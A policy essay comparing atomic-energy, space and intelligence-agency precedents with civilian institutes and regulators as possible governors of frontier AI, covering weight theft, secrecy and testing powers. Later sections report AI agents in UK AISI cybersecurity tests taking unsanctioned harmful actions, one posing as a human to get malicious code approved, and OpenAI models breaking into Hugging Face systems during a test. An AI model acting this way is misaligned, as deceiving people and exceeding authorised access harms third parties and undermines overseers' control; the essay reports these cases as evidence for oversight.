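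Truman began to give way two years later. In June 1950 he transferred 90 bomb assemblies without nuclear cores for training. He then allowed more to go to Britain, Guam and aircraft carriers, while the AEC kept the cores in the United States. In April 1951, with Chinese and Soviet forces gathering near Korea, he agreed to give the military a small number of complete weapons. The AEC's new chairman, Gordon Dean, had somehow heard of the request and telephoned the White House, but Truman had already made the decision by the time he saw Dean.

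President Eisenhower went much further. In 1953 he let the military have nuclear cores for the bomb assemblies it had already deployed. Until 1959 he left the most powerful weapons, those above 600 kilotons, with the AEC, even when they were at military bases. Wellerstein estimates that the AEC held all but a few dozen of about 1,000 bombs when Eisenhower took office, and that the military held 90% of some 18,000 when he left in 1961. Congress never had to vote on the change because the 1946 Act already let the President make it.

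The AEC's legal custody of the weapons had also come to mean little in practice. In 1950 the AEC had 11 people at the Baker storage site, while the military had about 500, who guarded, inspected and maintained the weapons under the AEC's supervision. By 1951 at least one member of the AEC considered its custody "an empty concept". An agency that depends on another organisation's staff may keep its legal powers long after it has lost the practical ability to use them.

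Wellerstein attributes the shift partly to the Soviet bomb, which made speed seem more important, and to later commissioners, who fought less hard than Lilienthal. He also cites changes in weapon design. Early bombs had removable cores, so one agency could keep the core while the other held the casing. Later bombs had sealed cores, which made divided custody much harder, though he points out that designers could have kept the parts separate if civilian custody had been the main concern.

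Even so, he thinks the AEC's different attitude to the weapons mattered in its first years, and he suspects that a more casual one could have led to disaster in Europe or Asia. His argument is plausible, partly because the United States had no nuclear-armed rival until 1949 and so had less reason to fear retaliation, but it is impossible to prove. Truman, who made the important decisions, might have been just as cautious if the Army had kept the bombs.

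The President kept the authority to use nuclear weapons after custody was transferred, although in 1957 Eisenhower allowed commanders to fire them without asking him in certain emergencies. In practice, the civilian check on nuclear war had moved from a commission of five to one elected person and anyone he authorised.

### Dissent and human experiments

Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos during the war, chaired the AEC's main scientific advisory committee when it opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman overruled the committee in January 1950. In 1954 an AEC panel held hearings on whether Oppenheimer was a security risk. The foreword to *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (McMillan, 2018) explains that Lewis Strauss, by then chairman of the AEC, convened the panel after years of disagreeing with Oppenheimer about the role of nuclear weapons.

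The panel found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one to recommend against restoring his security clearance. The AEC agreed, four to one. It had some real grounds for concern, because he had associated with communists and had lied to security officers during the war. But the panel also held his attitude to the hydrogen bomb against him, and Strauss had received FBI reports on Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. In 2022 the Secretary of Energy, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the decision because the process had been unfair.

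The scientists had wanted a civilian agency partly so that they could speak freely. Eight years after they got one, the AEC revoked the security clearance of its most famous adviser, J. Robert Oppenheimer. The AEC was still a civilian body, but a new chairman and a changed political climate were enough to produce this decision.

Doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retains it. The injections began under the Manhattan Project in 1945, and the last took place in July 1947, after the civilian Atomic Energy Commission had taken over. President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which reported in 1995 on work the government had sponsored between 1944 and 1974, concluded that, with one exception, the patients had probably not known they were part of an experiment that could not help them.

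In 1947 the AEC's general manager wrote letters that required patients' consent and some prospect of medical benefit. The committee found little sign that the requirement reached most researchers. AEC officials also kept reports of human experiments secret to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment, rather than to protect the country. The Defense Department adopted strict consent rules in 1953 but put them in a top-secret memorandum, so many of the people who needed to follow them could not read them. Because both institutions handled consent badly, outside scrutiny would probably have protected patients better than changing who was in charge.

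### Promoting and regulating the same industry

The 1946 Act allowed almost no private nuclear power. In 1954 Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act, which let companies own reactors under licence. The AEC then had to encourage the industry and protect the public from its hazards, while continuing to make nuclear weapons.

The AEC's two civilian duties conflicted. A tough safety rule could delay a reactor that the AEC wanted built, and the managers who developed reactors also controlled much of the money for safety research. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had failed to apply a new environmental law properly. At public hearings that began the next year, experts from the AEC's own laboratories said they doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as the AEC's rules assumed. The hearings made it look as if the AEC had been protecting the industry from concerns raised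 by AEC scientists.

On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. The law split it into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Research and Development Administration (U.S. Department of Energy, 2025). The first regulates safety, and the second took over research, promotion and the weapons factories. The second later became part of the Department of Energy, so a civilian department still makes American warheads.

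Splitting the AEC created a different problem. A regulator that only regulates gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for the electricity that plants produce, so it has a reason to be slow. Critics have accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of slowness for decades, while others think it is too close to the industry. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. The split made the conflict between safety and growth easier to see, since Congress could now hear from two agencies, but someone still had to decide how to balance the two.

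### NASA and the other space programme

The United States made a similar choice in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik. The Army and the Air Force both wanted to lead in space, and President Eisenhower at first leaned towards the Defense Department, but his science advisers persuaded him to propose a civilian agency. The law that created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) gave it most space activities, but left weapons, military operations and national defence to the Defense Department. The President would settle disputes over which agency was responsible for an activity.

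This division was cleaner than the one in 1946. The AEC ran both weapons and civilian research, and the secrecy that bombs required spread to power reactors. Congress told NASA to publish its results as widely as practicable, and NASA largely could because other agencies ran the most secret projects. The Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency built spy satellites under the cover of a scientific programme called Discoverer, and recovered their first film from orbit in August 1960.

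NASA gave the country an open, civilian space programme alongside a secret military one, which Eisenhower never meant it to replace. The two programmes used much of the same hardware. The rocket that put John Glenn into orbit in 1962 was a modified Atlas, a missile designed to carry nuclear warheads. A country can therefore assign the civilian uses of a dual-use technology to one agency and the military uses to another, provided it can tell the uses apart.

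### How far the analogy with AI goes

Atomic energy resembles AI most closely in the pressure for secrecy. Officials who believe an idea could help an enemy have strong reasons to restrict it, whether they are civilian or military. The Commerce Department is civilian, yet its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shut out allies as well as rivals, much as the 1946 Act did. Secrecy might be harder to enforce for AI research than for bombs. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, which its author had worked out without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. Thousands of people in many countries do AI research, and some of them would probably work out restricted ideas on their own.

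Both technologies also have military and civilian uses, but these are harder to separate in AI. A power reactor and a bomb are different machines, but the same AI model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its systems or help a spy break into them, depending on who uses it and why. NASA's arrangement would be difficult to copy because two agencies might need the same model and would have to divide its uses.

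Congress listened to dissenting atomic scientists partly because the country needed them to keep working. AI researchers have some of the same leverage today, but they may lose it if AI takes over most of the research. Oppenheimer's case suggests that they should ask for legal protection for dissent while they still have that leverage.

In 1946 the government already owned nearly everything that mattered in atomic energy, so Congress was moving property from one part of the state to another. Today, private companies own the frontier AI models, the computers that run them and much of the expertise. A government that wanted the AEC's powers over AI would have to buy these things, seize them or regulate companies that have good lawyers and many customers.

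Commercial use makes this harder still. Nobody outside government lost a product when the AEC took over the bomb. Millions of people and businesses already rely on AI, and a steward that restricted it would face complaints at once, as the Commerce Department did. For that reason, the AEC of 1946 is probably a less useful guide to AI than the AEC after 1954, which had to both help an industry grow and restrict it.

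The comparison between atomic energy and AI is weakest on custody. Plutonium is scarce, heavy and radioactive, and a bomb can be in only one place. Inspectors can count plutonium, and theft reduces the amount left. Model weights are files that someone can copy without the owner ever noticing. If a civilian commission and the Pentagon had quarrelled over weights in 1948, Truman could have given each a copy, and the commission would no longer have controlled how the weights were used, even though it still had them.

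The large clusters of chips that run advanced models are closer to plutonium than the weights are, because they are expensive, physical and hard to hide. One institution could hold the weights and another the chips, as the AEC once kept the bombs' cores while the military kept the casings. That arrangement would last only while strong models needed a lot of computing power. If engineers learned to run them on ordinary machines, anyone with a copy of the weights could use them without the institution that held the chips.

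## What is the case for security agencies?

The case for putting security agencies in charge of advanced AI starts with the fact that a thief can copy model weights without the owner noticing. Supporters argue that only a state can keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. They add that security agencies know how such services work, employ people cleared to handle that knowledge, and have a chain of command for emergencies.

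### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early version of the argument in *The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon, at least at first, and finds it absurd that the US government would leave a startup to build it.

In his view, a company cannot protect such a weapon from Chinese spies, and its chief executive should not command it. Democracies put elected governments in charge of their armed forces, and for centuries constitutions, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained that power. He writes that the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time they were tested. He is probably referring to OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days.

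Aschenbrenner also thinks regulation would be too slow for an intelligence explosion. Suppose safety tests look ambiguous and engineers want to delay the next training run by three months. Then spies report that China has stolen the current weights and is racing ahead. Somebody has to decide quickly, on poor evidence, whether to wait. He is not confident that a government would decide well, but he thinks leaving the decision to competing startups comes close to hoping for the best.

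He imagines a project resembling the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, in which AI companies and cloud providers more or less voluntarily join a national effort. Researchers would not have to be on the military payroll. Congress would pay for the project, and the Senate might confirm its senior officials. Companies would develop civilian uses once the dangerous period had passed.

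Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a forecast, though he also calls the project the only sane option. He expected some form of it by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred core researchers moving to a secure site. In October 2026 the leading American developers are still separate companies and nobody has announced such a site, but the forecast has about two years left. He was right that officials would step in once a model frightened them, as they did with Fable 5 in June. But they used export controls and a civilian testing unit, and Anthropic kept its model. The forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because "some form" of project could mean little more than large defence contracts.

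Aschenbrenner's argument about command supports control by an elected government more than control by a security agency, because a civilian department can answer to the President as directly as the Pentagon does. Security agencies do have staff on duty all night, practised emergency procedures and people cleared to read secret intelligence, all of which would help if someone were stealing a model. But Aschenbrenner relies partly on officers refusing illegal orders, and Davidson and colleagues expect AI to weaken that check.

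### What it would take to keep spies out

The argument about theft is stronger. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) drew on interviews with 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on which attackers each should stop.

| Level | Should probably stop | Examples of what it requires |
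|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups and disloyal employees | Staff use weights only through interfaces that make copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; vetting of investors; four layers |
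| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving users; supervised access for everyone; eight layers |

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. The claim that only a state can provide this level of security is therefore an informed judgement that some experts reject.

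One defence at the higher levels is a limit on how fast data can leave the hardware. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, whereas its answers are small. If the weights fill two terabytes and the hardware lets out at most 50 kilobytes a second, a thief who took over the whole connection would need about 15 months to copy the model, even if every other defence had failed. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits would interfere with legitimate work.

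Output limits do nothing to protect ideas. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a few lines of code or a short conversation can give away a method for improving AI systems. They mainly propose dividing the research into compartments so that few people know all of it. They think protecting it from the most capable states could also require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work. Some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation.

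### What the agencies know

Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that plans its defences from published cases will therefore underestimate its attackers. Security agencies know more, partly because they carry out such attacks themselves.

Security agencies also have an advantage in vetting. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security staff from AI companies, wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) plans for an attack equivalent to 1,000 skilled people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It proposes five grades of staff vetting, which it calls the strongest feasible private version of government clearances, but leaves open whether that would be good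 enough.

Weak market incentives for security are another reason for the state to get involved. Nevo notes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company bears only part of the harm when someone compromises its systems. If a foreign power hides a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits do not suffer in the meantime. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind rivals that do not.

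*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) concludes that China's spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security, wrote it after more than 100 interviews. One researcher told them of a running joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI lab. They also point out that American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, so the Chinese government may know more about OpenAI's progress than the American government does.

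Harris and Harris's public evidence is weaker than that conclusion. They cite real cases, including a former Google engineer who took AI secrets to Chinese firms and a hacking group that targeted OpenAI employees. These show that China is trying to penetrate AI companies and sometimes succeeds, but not that it has penetrated every one. Readers cannot check the anonymous interviews or redacted passages. Harris and Harris also point out that American data centres depend on parts made in China, and that replacing those suppliers would take years. A government project would face the same problem as companies.

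### Security without a national project

Not everyone who treats AI as a matter of national security wants the state to build it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI to nuclear and biological weapons but rejects a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. It argues that satellites could easily spot such a project and that China would not wait quietly while the United States tried to gain permanent dominance.

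"Superintelligence Strategy" favours deterrence. If one state makes a dangerous bid for dominance through AI, others can sabotage its project, first by corrupting data or disrupting training, then by attacking power and cooling systems, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. Each government knows this and so holds back. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already roughly describes the current situation. Under this strategy, security agencies would watch rival projects, prepare cyberattacks and warn companies about spies, but none of that requires them to run an AI project.

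Hendrycks and colleagues also reject the goal of securing American AI projects against a superpower. They say that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, that many others would struggle to get a security clearance, and that removing these researchers would send talent abroad. They would settle for security that stops terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders.

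This disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about more than cost. Deterrence works only if each side can watch and sabotage the other's project. An SL5 site would be harder to steal from, but also harder to watch or sabotage, so a nervous rival might attack before the site opened. But Hendrycks and colleagues have not shown that governments could reliably tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one. They suggest that AI inspectors could report whether a site follows agreed rules without revealing its secrets, though they call this idea speculative.

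### The agencies' own leaks

The case for having security agencies guard AI depends partly on how well they have guarded their own secrets. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts widely attribute to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign computers. One of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows.

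North Korean hackers used EternalBlue in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, according to the American and British governments. RAND says the attack infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. A month later Russian military hackers used the same tool in NotPetya, which RAND says cost organisations more than $10 billion. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, so victims who had not installed it bear some of the blame. But the flaw had existed for years, and press reports say the NSA used it for much of that time before warning Microsoft.

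The CIA also lost its hacking tools, which WikiLeaks began to publish in March 2017. A court later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft. An internal CIA task force found that the unit that built the tools had put building weapons ahead of protecting its own systems, and that staff had shared administrator passwords. It also concluded that if the thief had given the tools to a foreign state instead of WikiLeaks, the CIA might never have found out.

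That finding weakens the claim that an agency would notice the theft of model weights. But the leaks do not show that companies would do better. RAND's list of badly breached organisations includes Google and Microsoft as well as American intelligence agencies. I would not infer much from the number of known breaches, because the agencies attract the most capable attackers and the public never hears about the secrets they successfully protect. The agencies' motives are more useful evidence. Both wanted to attack other people's systems, and this affected how they handled flaws and defences.

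### What they did with the power to watch

In 1975 the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies after the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. The committee found that the NSA and its predecessors had obtained copies of millions of international telegrams from cable companies over three decades. It also found that the CIA had opened almost a quarter of a million letters. The FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King Jr. and sent him an anonymous letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself.

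Congress responded with permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, a secret court to approve surveillance. A more recent case, Section 702 of the surveillance law, shows how well this system works. It lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, which also picks up the messages of Americans who write to those foreigners. FBI staff can then search the collection for an American's name or email address.

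In its annual transparency reports, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported about 2.96 million of those searches for the year to November 2021, 119,383 for the next year, 57,094 for the year after and 5,518 for the year to November 2024. A large part of the first figure came from one investigation, in which the FBI searched for possible victims of foreign hacking. The counts do not separate lawful searches from unlawful ones, so the fall does not by itself prove that the FBI became more law-abiding.

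The court's opinions are better evidence of that. In 2022 the court called the FBI's violations "persistent and widespread". In one case an analyst had searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, although only a handful had enough connection to foreign activity to justify the search. The FBI tightened its rules and training, and a 2023 opinion found that compliance had improved.

So the agencies are better supervised now than they were in the 1960s, and supervision can change what they do. But some programmes ran for decades before the Church Committee uncovered them, and the FBI's searches improved only after years of violations. In an intelligence explosion, a correction that took years could come too late.

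### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, objects to secrecy no matter who practises it. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he expects that, by default, the organisation that trains the first AGI will keep it in-house for some time and use it to speed up further research. Only a small group, and perhaps a few officials, would know how capable it was.

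He calls this unsafe because only that group could look for signs of misalignment. Most of the scientists who might recognise a problem would not know there was anything to examine. Those inside would be busy, depend on the project's leaders for their jobs, and have strong reasons to believe that all was well.

A larger group is more likely to notice a flaw. If each of n people has an independent chance p of noticing it, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, a team of 20 finds the flaw about 18% of the time, and 300 people find it about 95% of the time. These numbers are invented, and they overstate the benefit of openness because outsiders usually see less than insiders and people with similar training miss the same things. A warning also achieves nothing if the leaders ignore it. But the calculation suggests that members of a small team would have to be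 much better than outsiders at noticing flaws to make up for the team's size.

Kokotajlo calls secrecy unethical because it would let a few people decide what an extremely powerful system is for, without the knowledge of the people affected. If the system obeyed its makers, they could use it to take power, and secrecy would hide both their plan and the instructions they had given the AI.

This argument applies to companies too, and they already keep much of their internal use of AI private. But security agencies have a stronger deterrent against disclosure, because an employee who reveals classified information may go to prison, while one who warns the public about a company's model may lose their job and face a lawsuit.

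Aschenbrenner could answer that openness would hand the technology to China. That is a strong reply if openness means publishing model weights, but Kokotajlo's argument does not require publishing them. A project could keep its weights secret and still tell the public what its systems can do, what goals it trains them to follow and which safety tests they failed. Research methods are harder to share safely, because a full account of a safety problem may also explain how to build a better model, but fewer people can check the project's work as it withholds more of its ideas.

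### Could cleared inspectors do the checking?

Defenders of a secret project can reasonably reply that the government could give clearances to independent scientists, inspectors and members of Congress, who could then examine everything without revealing it to China. The two American laboratories that design nuclear warheads, Los Alamos and Livermore, have reviewed each other's designs in secret for decades. The Section 702 case also offers some support, since officials with clearances found many of the FBI's violations.

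Inspectors of this kind are probably good at finding out whether somebody broke a known rule, because they can, for example, compare a log of searches with a legal standard. Misalignment is harder to detect because nobody yet has a complete list of what to look for, and the person who spots a new kind of failure might be a graduate student in Toronto whom no one had considered for a clearance. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about who could get a clearance, many of the people best placed to spot such failures would be ineligible.

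Inspectors also depend on what the agency tells them. In 2011 John Bates, a judge on the surveillance court, wrote that for the third time in less than three years the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection programme. Dividing a project into compartments makes this worse, because an inspector who sees one part may not know that the others exist.

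Even fully informed overseers can share an agency's assumptions. From 2006 the secret surveillance court, which heard only from the government, repeatedly approved the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and the intelligence committees knew about it. After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in 2013, its opponents could challenge it in an ordinary court. In 2015 a federal appeals court heard both sides and ruled that Congress had never authorised it.

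Cleared inspectors therefore solve part of the problem. They are much better than no inspectors, and they may be the only people who can safely examine model weights or details of a foreign attack. But they are a poor substitute for wide scientific scrutiny of whether an AI system is aligned, and an agency can get rid of a critic by withdrawing a clearance, as the Atomic Energy Commission did to Oppenheimer. Inspectors would do better if the law let them publish their conclusions without the agency's approval, and if some of them had the job of arguing against the project.

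### Guarding AI and running it

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two proposals as one. Under the first, security agencies protect AI projects by testing defences, warning of attacks, helping to vet staff and guarding buildings. Someone else decides which models to train, whether they are safe and who may use them. Under the second, the agencies make those decisions too. Testing the models, in which the NSA already has a role, falls between the two.

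Nevo describes the first arrangement in detail. The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems four times a year, using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and the passwords of real employees, and companies would have to fix the weaknesses these attacks exposed. The intelligence agencies would report on threats and speed up security clearances for key staff. The government would also own highly secure data centres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars, and run them through partnerships like those at the Energy Department's national laboratories, where contractors manage government-owned sites.

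The arguments about theft and expertise support this arrangement well but hardly support the second, because knowing how Chinese hackers break into a network doesn't help anyone judge whether a model is aligned or decide how to share its benefits. People outside the agencies can also use some of this expertise. Thiergart and colleagues base their building rules on those for rooms where officials handle intelligence secrets, and Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, contributed to the draft.

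An agency that guards an AI project could still end up in charge of it, by deciding who gets a clearance, controlling access to the data centre and being the only body that understands the threat. Similarly, the Atomic Energy Commission's legal custody of nuclear bombs came to mean little once it relied on the military's staff to guard and maintain them. A security agency might also want the AI for its own use. The Pentagon buys AI from private companies, and has already clashed with Anthropic over how it may use Claude.

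A government that wants security agencies to guard AI without running it would have to write limits on them into law before they start. The law could bar the agencies from using or altering the models they protect, require them to report dangerous flaws to the developer, and let staff who lose a clearance appeal to someone outside the agency. The project would also need enough security experts of its own to tell when the agencies were exaggerating a threat. The limits would be harder to enforce in a crisis, when the agencies would have the best information about the danger and the strongest claim to act on it, and a President might well hand them control.

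## What is the case for civilian public bodies?

In a crisis, a President can refuse to hand AI to the security agencies only if another public body already has the staff, powers and knowledge to act. Supporters of civilian bodies want governments to set up such a body before a crisis. They argue that it could publish its findings, answer publicly to courts and legislatures, consider jobs and rights as well as foreign threats, and work with scientists who cannot get a security clearance.

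In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, published findings from its cybersecurity tests. The Indian Express reported that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, had taken harmful actions during the tests without being told to. The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One created fake online identities and posed as a human while seeking approval to run malicious code on a live website. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs and found no real-world harm. The results embarrassed both UK AISI, whose tests had let the agents reach real systems, and two companies whose cooperation it needs. A security agency would have had more reason to keep the findings secret.

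Legislative scrutiny has worked less smoothly. In September UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to its new Mythos 5.1 model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. But the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that a meeting with UK AISI it had requested in July was still unconfirmed almost two months later. A written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that ministers also decline to give ongoing updates on which models UK AISI is testing.

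Civilian bodies can also study questions that would look sinister for an intelligence agency to study. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI has published research showing that chatbots can change people's political opinions. If GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, ran experiments on how to sway British voters, many people would object, whatever its motives.

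Civilian bodies can also work more easily with foreign scientists. A minister quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) says UK AISI coordinates a ten-member network, including Kenya, Singapore and the EU, that develops ways to measure AI. UK AISI's first grants for alignment research went to 60 projects in eight countries. By contrast, Watney writes in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that classified channels between AI companies and the US government are closed to many of the best researchers because officials have no quick way to vet people born abroad.

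These advantages depend on what the law lets a civilian body do. Three common designs are an institute that tests with the developer's consent, a regulator that punishes companies for breaking rules, and an agency that must approve a product before anyone can sell it.

### Testing by consent

UK AISI began work in November 2023 and has no regulatory powers. It relies on voluntary agreements with developers, who let its staff examine models before release, sometimes with reduced safeguards. The staff try to make a model do something dangerous, then tell the developer what they found. In one test, the model has to complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. By spring 2026 UK AISI had tested more than 30 models, according to the annual report of DSIT, the science ministry that then housed it.

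UK AISI can't make a developer hand over a model, fix a flaw or delay a release. This probably helps it learn more, because a company has less to fear from showing its problems to a body that can't fine it, but the company can also stop showing them.

In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard reported that a British official confirmed the request (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that when a country relies on others' technology, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models,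 minister says*).

A law requiring tests would strengthen UK AISI's position, and in August Narayan did not rule one out. Britain could ban the sale of untested models, but a developer might then leave the British market, or the developer's home government might forbid it to comply. A government with a larger market would have more leverage.

### Fines and restrictions

The European Union has that leverage. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees compliance. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

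The strictest duties apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

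A panel of independent scientists can alert the EU's AI Office to a danger. If the Office suspects a problem, it can demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it from the market.

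Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion. It could appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. An appeal gives the company a public hearing before judges, which Anthropic did not get in June before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5.

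The EU AI Act has two gaps that matter for advanced AI. It exempts systems that governments use solely for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble also says the duties on models should not normally apply to a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, unless that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. The rules might therefore not cover a model that only did AI research inside a company.

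The EU AI Office also promotes European AI, so it has a version of the double duty that troubled the Atomic Energy Commission.

### Permission in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a stronger position. A company that wants to sell a new drug must first prove to the FDA that the drug is safe and effective.

Before testing a new drug on people, a company submits its laboratory and animal results to the FDA and waits 30 days, during which the FDA can block the trial. Human trials usually go through three phases. The company then applies for approval and hands over its data, which FDA scientists analyse for themselves. Inspectors may visit the factory. The FDA aims to decide standard cases within ten months of accepting the application for review, and urgent ones within six. It can withdraw the drug later if new dangers appear.

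The FDA rarely has trouble getting information because a company that withholds it may not get its product approved. UK AISI has to ask developers for access, and the EU AI Office may have to demand it. Under a licensing system, however, a developer loses money for every month it withholds information.

Licensing fits AI imperfectly because an AI model, unlike an untested drug in storage, can do damage while its developer is still testing it. OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. A licence required only for release would have come too late to prevent this, so an AI licensing agency would also need to approve some training runs and internal tests.

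The FDA can also say in advance what would count as success in a trial, such as fewer heart attacks among patients who take the drug. Nobody has an equally good test of whether an AI system is aligned. Until someone does, a licence might show only that the developer followed the required procedure.

### Money, staff and powers

Small organisations do most of the work of overseeing frontier models. The table compares UK AISI, the EU AI Office, and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's counterpart to UK AISI.

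| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | National Institute of Standards and Technology | European Commission |
| Yearly funding | £66 million, about $89 million | About $15 million | Part of the Commission's wider spending |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than 125 in 2025, including those who promote AI |
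| Source of information | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal duties to report, demands for documents, its own evaluations |
| Powers over developers | None | None | Orders to reduce risks, market restrictions, fines |

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute itself, and the American ones from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which reported in summer 2026 that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding claim is correct. CAISI had $10 million from Congress and a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a government technology fund, which makes $15 million a year. At October's exchange rate, UK AISI had 5.9 times as much, or almost nine times as much if the loan is excluded.

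The funding gap between UK AISI and CAISI will probably grow. Britain's October 2026 budget gave UK AISI an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If spread over three years, the money would raise UK AISI's budget to about £106 million a year. Watney thinks CAISI could do everything the US government's AI plan assigns to it for about $84 million a year, slightly less than UK AISI gets now.

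UK AISI's extra funding seems to improve its results. Transformer reports that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This evidence is only suggestive, because CAISI may have found weaknesses that the companies did not mention. Watney and Transformer are not fully independent of each other as sources on CAISI's needs, because Watney works for Transformer's main funder, the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving.

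### A civilian institute with links to GCHQ

UK AISI is a civilian body, but it has always had ties to the security services. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and announced a team to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, the interior ministry. That September Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became interim director. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, the appointment would probably strengthen the institute's ties with the intelligence agencies. De Zoete, who had advised a prime minister on AI, was director by September 2026.

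It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helps the public and businesses defend themselves. In October 2026 the government asked the two to develop ways to contain AI agents that get out of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

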